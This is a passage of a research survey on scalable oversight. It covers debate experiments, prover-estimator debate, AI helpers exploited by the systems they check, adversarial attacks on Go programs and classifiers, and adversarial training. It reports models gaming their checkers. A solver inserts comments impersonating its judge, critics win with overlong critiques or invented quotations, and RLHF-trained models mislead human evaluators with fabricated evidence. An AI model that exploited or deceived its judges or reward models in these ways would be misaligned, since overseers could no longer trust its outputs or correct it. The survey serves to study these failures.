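When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations and responded poorly to its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were still right 87% of the time when it was the only expert and defended a wrong answer. This suggests that an opponent helps most against skilled deception.

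Michael and colleagues also found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. They expect more capable debaters to leave out important evidence less often, but dishonest debaters would improve as well. The dishonest debaters in the study may not have found the best ways to mislead a judge, and the judges had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand.

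In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, again hiding a text from the judge. Here too, human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who did have prior beliefs. They asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments, and roughly half started with a mistaken view of the topic. The study had 507 participants across all its human experiments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

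The debate group began about ten points below the consultancy group and finished about nine points above it, so its 16-point gain overstates the advantage in final accuracy. The result is also far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues obtained. One likely reason is that these debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so judges had less they could trust. The judges also read finished debates and could not ask questions.

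Combining several judges' verdicts helped. Majority voting reached 62.5% after debate, and giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding added nothing. Voting is still open to Christiano's objection that an argument which misleads most people will win the vote.

A skilled debater can look for arguments that exploit weaknesses in human judgement. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness, for example by adding jargon, extra length or faulty logic. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. None of the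 four kinds of manipulation had a statistically significant effect by itself.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models, so they selected for manipulations that might work. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the faulty logic. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the effect would remain after a reply.

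### Model judges

Developers can't have people judge every debate when training involves very many of them, so they would use a model to judge at least some. The evidence on model judges is more mixed.

Model judges, like people, do better when debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that selecting the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves and trained a judge whose confidence matched how often it was right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Julian Michael explains that an earlier model judge had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy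 look worse than it should. With the better-calibrated judge, accuracy still rose as the debaters grew stronger, and only debate showed a significant improvement.

Some of that benefit comes from retrieving evidence. When the judge can already see all the evidence, any benefit has to come from the opponent helping her check it. In that setting, a second 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering the question directly. Carro and colleagues got similarly uneven results from the debates they had shown to people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

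Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarise objections as testimony instead of checking them.

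In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but all four became less reliable as the supervised model grew stronger.

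These experiments mostly measure verdicts on finished debates, but a judge faces more pressure during training. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and had no access to the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

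Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a critic as well. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The impersonation did not develop, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Even solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction, because correct solutions won more often.

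The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge mistook for good ones. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that may be too short to explain a subtle error. They think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made the judge more reliable again.

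In another test, they asked the solver to write its solution as short numbered steps, with no critic present. Accuracy peaked below that of ordinary solutions and then fell rapidly. They suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. At least in this experiment, adding an opponent protected a weak judge, but making the steps visible did not.

Their results also complicate the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

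### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win by supporting a false claim with many steps that are each hard to check. Its opponent may be unable to identify the wrong step, even if it can infer that there must be one. Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose in experiments with debate.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a suitably chosen large number. Suppose a claimant says such a number is prime, splits the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims that each contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but the challenger can't tell which because it can't find the factor. If it picks a range at random, it will almost certainly pick one where the claimant is right, and lose. In this case the challenger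 could show the judge the quick test, but many disputed questions have no such shortcut.

The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but this removes the advantage of following a single path. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but changes the opponent's task. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

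In the example, the estimator could give each range a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of containing no factor. These probabilities are compatible with one range containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't point to any probability that is wrong by more than a tiny amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do something like this using little more computation than the prover, so the estimator wins if neither side can find the flaw.

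The drawback is that some honest provers also lose. If the number really were prime, a prover that used the same million ranges would lose, because lowering each probability by a millionth would put the conclusion in doubt. To win, an honest prover needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change very slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to software with good test coverage, where no single test has to be conclusive. A 2026 revision of the proof corrected an error in their definition of stability.

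With that condition, the protocol is complete for claims that have a stable argument the prover can find. Soundness does not depend on stability, so the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. But an honest estimator beats a dishonest prover only on average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution, so the result does not cover an attacker who searches for unusual questions. The proof also assumes that human answers to the smallest questions are correct, which fails if an attacker can mislead people about those questions.

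The only reported attempt to train language models on the protocol, Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), did not get far enough to test it. The models had one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, but the models may just have been too weak.

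### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for a model trained through debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, this safety case relies on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

Convergence matters because the theory describes models that have settled into their best strategies. Irving and colleagues hoped that ordinary training would come close to this, but warned that models might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against lies, and then start losing to them. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, both players seemed to stop improving after a while, with no clear sign of cycling between strategies, but this does not show that they had found their best ones.

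Exploration is a problem because training can reward only the arguments that the models try. If the critic never finds the objection that would expose a certain kind of lie, the solver can keep using that lie to win. A critic's knowledge can also fail to affect the outcome, as with the critic that could identify wrong solutions but struggled to convince the judge.

Even if training meets all these conditions, it meets them only on the questions developers used. A model may have learned to be honest about ordinary expense claims because an opponent would have exposed its lies. Whether it will read a retouched receipt correctly depends on how well that training carries over to inputs designed to fool it.

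## The case that the checker becomes the target

A safety case for debate depends on the judge's verdicts being worth learning from. FAR.AI questioned that assumption in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, and extended the doubt to most methods that use one AI system to train or check another. The essay distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from the helpers that train or verify it, such as a model that judges debates or one that predicts how people would rate an answer.

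FAR.AI's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task, which would include helpers. An outsider who exploits the main system causes some wrong decisions, but if the main system exploits a helper during training, developers reward the wrong behaviour and the main system may carry it into everything it does later. FAR.AI therefore worries more about weak helpers than about a weak main system.

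### Ability and incentive

Whether the main system will exploit a helper depends partly on its computing power and its knowledge of the helper, both of which make exploitation easier. That knowledge can range from a rough idea of the helper's tests to its full code and parameters.

The incentive to exploit the helper is strongest when the helper's verdict is the main system's reward. FAR.AI points out that even then, the "adversary" may just be gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score.

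FAR.AI rated five approaches on both counts. The ratings are its own subjective judgements.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification of an imitation-trained model | High | Low | Medium |
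| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In reward learning, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to score well with the reward model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers usually penalise the first model for differing too much from its starting version.

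Debate gets the same rating because the judge's verdict is again the reward. An opponent is supposed to stop a model from tricking the human judge, but FAR.AI argues that an opponent cannot help against something that fools both the judge and the models assisting her.

Amplification gives a model less incentive to exploit other models. In the version FAR.AI considers, a model that imitates people can question copies of itself. It gains nothing by fooling a copy, and it has a reason to avoid questions that would make one fail. But FAR.AI rates its ability to exploit the copies as high, because it may know its own weaknesses well. A harmful question to one copy could also still corrupt the others, which is the problem Christiano's security amplification was meant to solve.

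Auditing tools test a model without training it, so the model gets no direct reward for fooling them. FAR.AI still rates the incentive to fool them as medium, because developers are unlikely to discard an expensive model that fails one test. They will probably adjust the training and test again, which gives the model another chance to pass for the wrong reason.

### How easily people are fooled

The argument would matter less if people were much harder to fool than models, because people could then catch whatever got past the helpers. Researchers have tested how well people resist altered images, answers from trained models and persuasion, but never in a procedure that splits a decision into small steps.

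In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten image classifiers an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the human eye does, then altered photographs to mislead all ten at once. They showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes were visible, but small enough that someone with unlimited time would normally still give the original label.

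Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals. The changes might simply have degraded the pictures, so the researchers also tested the added pattern upside down. Of the 35, 22 were less accurate with the pattern the right way up than with it upside down. In another test, the picture showed neither of the two options, such as an aeroplane altered so that the classifiers would label it a dog. People chose the option targeted by the alteration more often than chance.

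These attacks generally failed on people who had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether unhurried human vision is more robust or whether attacks designed on this kind of classifier don't carry over to it. A clerk who can study receipt 4 for as long as she likes is in a much better position than their participants. Splitting decisions into steps could weaken that advantage if it gave her many more items to check in the same working day.

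Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a situation closer to the one FAR.AI describes. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the reward came from models of human judgement, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because their evaluators tended to write only two or three simple tests per program.

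People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people evaluating answers to the reading questions had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students evaluating programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often afterward. The table also gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, which is an estimate of the human checker's soundness error.

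| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. Some of these programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, which the model had never seen, but one of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests.

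The programming result is a reason to be wary of small checks in particular. A test is about as easy to check as a step can be, and each evaluator's tests gave genuine results. But the tests covered too few of the inputs on which the program could fail, much as the clerk's receipts cover only part of what makes a claim valid.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. The experiment doesn't show that people would do as badly with better procedures. Evaluators had three minutes, which is too short to read the whole passage, and they judged each answer as a whole, with nobody arguing against the model. During training, an automatic stand-in replaced human evaluators, so people had no chance to notice a new trick and correct it.

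Persuasion could be a bigger problem for judges, who have to weigh what a capable model tells them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

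Most of the AI models' advantage seems to come from writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

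However, these participants were not checking anything. A policy position has no agreed right answer, so changing one's mind is not necessarily a mistake, and no opponent challenged the AI. The effect of length is encouraging for small steps, because a checker would see one short claim at a time instead of many at once. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. The effect of AI on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would be too late if a judge's verdict had already been used as a reward.

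### Superhuman Go programs

A more hopeful view is that exploitable systems are not capable enough yet, and that a superhuman checker would have few weaknesses. Go is a good test of this because Go programs became superhuman years ago and learn by playing against opponents that are trying to beat them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers trained an attacker through games against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters.

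When KataGo played without search, the first attacker tricked it into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. The researchers gave KataGo a rule against such passes and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The new attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The original KataGo lost 72% of its games against the new attacker even when searching 10 million positions per move.

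The attackers were weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat them, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's search is also evidence about decomposition, because it combines the network's judgements of many positions into a better decision than the network could make alone. FAR.AI compares this to amplification. Searching only 32 positions was enough to defeat the passing trick, but no practical amount of search reliably stopped the ring attack. KataGo's judgements all shared the same flaw, as did the identical copies in Christiano's sabotage example.

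KataGo's developer later trained the program on positions from such attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted their attacker to the December 2023 version and won 65% of games against it when it searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer added more attack positions in February 2024, but a further adaptation still won 56% of games against the May version when it searched 65,536. Both rates are lower than the original attack achieved against a KataGo not trained on attack positions, so the training helped but did not remove the weakness.

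KataGo is a player, not a checker, and it didn't have to justify its moves. The results show that great ability doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that every capable checker has a weakness this easy to exploit. Since amateurs could beat the attacker, people do not seem to share KataGo's weakness. This supports another of FAR.AI's recommendations, to use several checkers that work in different ways, so that one may still detect an attack when the others fail.

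### Exploits as a cost in samples

In the online discussion that followed FAR.AI's essay, one commenter argued that RLHF can work without a robust reward model if people keep rating new outputs during training:

1. The main system finds a kind of output that the reward model scores too highly.
2. People see examples among its recent outputs and rate them poorly.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on these ratings, and the exploit stops paying.
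4. The main system may find another exploit, and the process repeats.

On this view, poor robustness makes training less efficient, because developers need more human ratings to reach the same result. The reward model can misjudge many strange outputs as long as it judges the ones the main system currently produces correctly. The commenter expected larger models to need fewer samples and thought the same reasoning applied to debate.

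FAR.AI's own experiments give this some support. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, researchers attacked language models that sorted text, for example into spam and ordinary email, by adding ten tokens (short pieces of text) to each input. Larger models were only slightly harder to fool, and not consistently. Once the researchers began training the models on attacked examples, size helped much more. On film reviews, a stronger version of the attack still fooled the smaller models about half the time after ten rounds of training. It fooled the larger models about half the time after three rounds and less than 20% of the time after ten. All of these models were small by current standards, and the attacks were narrow.

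One of the FAR.AI essay's authors replied to the commenter that correcting the reward model could still take an impractical number of ratings. That number might grow steadily if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. He expected the problem to get worse when developers train models to do things no human can do, because this takes far more feedback than bringing out an ability the model already has.

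He also worried that before the correction arrives, training will already have strengthened some part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might then teach that part to hide better instead of removing it. The commenter thought a fooled reward model would mostly just make the product worse, and that companies would notice early enough to fix it. Neither had an experiment that could settle this.

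The reply depends most on the second step, in which people recognise the exploit. The commenter accepted that people have to be robust against the main system even if the reward model doesn't have to be. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that the model gave to reading questions after training. More ratings of that quality would have rewarded many of the errors they were supposed to correct. The reply also doesn't cover outsiders who attack the finished model.

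### Resisting only the provers that turn up

Strict soundness requires that no possible prover can fool the checker, which may be a stronger guarantee than developers need. During training, developers know which model they are training and can limit how far it changes between human ratings. A checker is still useful if some argument could fool it but the model never finds that argument.

FAR.AI proposes a way to make this easier. Developers would periodically return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it with the current, corrected checker. A new exploit could then fool the checker once without permanently affecting the main system, provided the same exploit did not work again. Developers could also compare models trained with the older and newer checkers, since a large difference might reveal an unnoticed exploit. In the later discussion, the essay's co-author expected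 this approach to need many more samples than ordinary RLHF.

The safety of such a checker depends on how well its developers predict the opponents it will face, because they can't choose those opponents once the system is in public use. KataGo learned to beat copies of itself in training, then lost to an attacker that played Go worse than an amateur. The main system also changes as it learns, so a checker's error rate on early outputs may be a poor guide to its error rate on later ones. Experiments are needed to test whether training against deceptive provers can prepare a checker for unfamiliar ones.

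Both replies work best when mistakes are frequent enough to notice and easy enough to undo. Suppose a payments model makes one disastrous transfer in every million decisions. People who review 10,000 randomly chosen decisions have only about a 1% chance of seeing such a transfer. If an outsider can trigger the mistake with an unusual invoice, it might never occur during training. Correcting the model after the first such transfer would not recover the money.

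The commenter had assumed that no single decision does great harm, and FAR.AI agrees that many errors are tolerable in that setting. Its example is a self-driving car whose reward model mistakenly favours circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passenger's time, but the reward model would still heavily penalise crashes. If a decision could cause a crash, the checker has to be right before the car acts.

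## The case for training on attacks, with and without people

KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by training the program on examples of it. This did not require KataGo to explain its moves or anyone to check them. Researchers who favour this approach think that robustness comes mainly from exposure to attacks, and that a model can gain it without explaining its decisions.

They argue that a model learns from its training examples, while an attacker looks for inputs that differ from them. A clerk could check every step of a model's work on ten thousand honest expense claims without the model ever being trained on a retouched receipt. Adversarial training would produce retouched receipts, pair them with the correct totals and train the model on them. It can also deal with failures that nobody can put into words. No step in a written explanation corresponds to the pattern that caused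 the panda to be labelled a gibbon, but a program can generate thousands of such patterns.

### A search for the worst input

Ordinary training looks for parameters that keep a model's average cost low on its training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal, which is now the standard way to describe adversarial training:

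min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As in the panda attack, J is the cost, θ the model's parameters, x an input and y its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as all those that move no pixel by more than ε. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the cost most. The developer then looks for parameters that minimize the average (E) of these worst costs.

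The attacker's part is the inner search. Mądry and colleagues used a method called projected gradient descent, which repeats the panda attack in smaller steps:

1. The program starts from a random point among the allowed changes to an image.
2. It computes how the cost changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the cost.
3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, the program returns it to the limit.
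4. The program repeats the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. The search can move the pixel in steps of 2 to anywhere between 92 and 108, and it can reverse direction if changes to other pixels alter which direction is best. The original panda attack took a single step, so it could not make such corrections.

In the outer update, the developer keeps the original label for the altered image that the search found and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on that image. The next search runs against the updated model, so the training examples keep changing as the model improves.

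If the loss is low for every change in S, no allowed attack can succeed. But the search cannot try every change, so it might miss one with a high loss. To find out how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that other attacks using the same gradient information would not do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated inputs with a far higher loss.

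Their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. The figure was 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and neither network produced explanations for its answers.

### What the search leaves out

The guarantee covers only the changes in S. If S allows only tiny shifts in each pixel, it excludes retouching a receipt so that 38 euros reads as 88, because that changes a few pixels by a large amount. A developer could enlarge S, but then the correct label might change too. When the changes are too small for a person to notice, a picture of a panda still shows a panda, and the program can reuse the original label without human review. Larger edits can change what the picture shows, so a person has to look at the result and decide on the label.

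The search also adds computation to training. Each step requires its own gradient calculation, so training with a ten-step search needs about eleven times as many as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks also had to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

Text is harder still, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Automatic attacks usually swap words for near-synonyms, on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. Real attackers make much larger edits and learn from one another's successes. Researchers needed attacks written by people to test whether training on word swaps helps against human attackers.

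### People as attackers

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is one of the largest collections of such attacks. It uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers received a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a statement that would make the model answer wrongly. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

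One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly classified this as following from the passage. Other people then labelled each successful attack. An example counted as a genuine model error if two of them agreed with the writer, and a third person settled disagreements.

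The researchers trained a new model on the results and repeated the process twice, collecting about 163,000 training examples in all. The share of submissions that exposed a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.6% in the third, and writers needed more attempts. But the later rounds also used a stronger type of model, so these figures don't show how much the training on attacks contributed.

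The scores of a single type of model, BERT, are more informative. After training on ordinary examples and the first two rounds of attacks, BERT got 45.2% of the test questions right on the second round but only 33.4% on the third, where the material was new to it. That is no better than chance, since guessing would get about 33% right. Training on third-round attacks raised its third-round score to 46.1%. Adding the second round's examples also helped against earlier attacks, raising BERT's first-round score from 44.2% to 57.3%.

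Writers trying to fool a model might also produce examples so odd that training on them harms the model on other inputs. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised study in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They asked 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool one of two models and earned a bonus for each success, while others wrote ordinary questions with no model present. The project cost about $50,000 and took seven months.

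Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial questions from earlier research. RoBERTa, for example, scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher than a version trained on ordinary questions. But on 12 question collections from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse. These collections measure how well a model handles unfamiliar material rather than how well it resists an attacker, but a company that deploys the model needs both.

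Training only on successful attacks did the most harm. BERT then answered 34.5% of the original test questions exactly right, compared with 48.6% after training on the same number of newly written ordinary questions. With the original training data mixed in, both versions scored about 72%.

More rounds may help more than a larger single round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected examples for 20 rounds, all about the same ten passages. One group of writers worked without a model, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test was nearly 1,000 statements that experts wrote without trying to fool a model.

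In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, training on ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds, then stopped helping much. By the twentieth round, the model trained on attacks against a changing model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. These attacks were more varied and became harder with each round. This suggests that Kaushik and colleagues might have seen a different result if they had continued past one round. However, Wallace and colleagues used the same ten passages for training and testing, and the improvement was in general accuracy.

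### Word swaps and imitations of people

People are too slow to write an attack for every training update, so several groups have tried to generate more attacks from the ones people write. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) started with a BERT model trained on the first round of *Adversarial NLI*. They added attacks generated by various programs to the training data and tested the model on all three rounds. The table shows its accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

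| Attacks used in training | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round human attacks only | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Plus word swaps (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Plus word swaps (BERT-Attack) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Plus imitations of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Plus imitations steered towards the right label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

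The word-swapping programs altered human attacks without learning how people write them. Training on their output made the model worse at resisting human attacks in the first two rounds and made little difference in the third. Training on imitations worked much better. A language model learned from first-round attacks and wrote new ones, often by recombining phrases. In the steered version, a small classifier also steered each word choice towards a sentence with the intended label.

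Attacks that often fool a model are not always good to train on. TextFooler's correctly labelled attacks fooled every model in the study at least 94% of the time, more often than attacks by people, but they were useless for training. The plain imitations helped the model far more, and label accuracy did not explain the difference. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each program, 51% of TextFooler's labels were right, compared with 39% for the plain imitations. The researchers found this surprising and had no explanation.

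Even the best model in the study got more than half of the second- and third-round attacks wrong, and its accuracy on ordinary examples fell. The researchers did not ask people to attack the improved models, so the results measure how well those models handle previously collected attacks, not how long they would resist someone studying them.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had people attack its finished models. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether adversarial training could almost completely prevent a particular kind of failure. Their concern was systems in which one mistake could be catastrophic, but they chose a harmless task on which people could easily recognise a failure.

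A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A separate classifier estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and the system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold. Letting an injury through counted as a catastrophe. The classifier was therefore a checker, but it gave no reasons for its scores, and nobody asked the story model to justify its sentences.

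The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled, then attacked it in three ways. First, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, while watching its score. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful passages, and people labelled the paraphrases that got past the classifier. Finally, contractors rewrote violent passages in an editor that highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top.

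The training sets from these attacks contained 1,492 passages written by hand, 12,514 paraphrases and 4,904 rewrites. The researchers retrained the classifier after each kind of attack, and partway through collecting the handwritten passages and the rewrites. They then measured how long a contractor took to find a new failure. The table gives the average time, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

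| Attacker | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor without the editor's tools | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| Contractor with the tools | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the attacker's work in both cases. The failures that contractors found after training also seemed less flagrant. The worst of ten passages that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. One researcher rated the passages without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

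Doubling the attacker's work is a small gain for a system that is never supposed to fail. Christiano wanted every round of security amplification to multiply that work, but training on Redwood's three kinds of attack doubled it only once in total. A person with the right tools could still get past the classifier in under half an hour.

Adversarial training did not measurably improve the classifier on ordinary stories either. It missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. Most of its reliability came from the threshold, which was so strict that the system rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This did little harm in storytelling, because many different sentences can continue a story, and readers liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. A strict threshold would do much more harm with expense claims, because an honest employee whose claim is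 rejected has no other claim to submit in its place.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He had hoped for a far lower failure rate and thought the classifier had probably not improved against some other kinds of attack. Contractors tended to reuse a few strategies, so training covered only part of what an attacker might try.

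The team later regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. After publishing the results, a researcher spent about 40 minutes using the editor and found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the rejection threshold. The researchers also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. That would make it more likely to reject passages that looked like attacks, but no better at identifying injuries.

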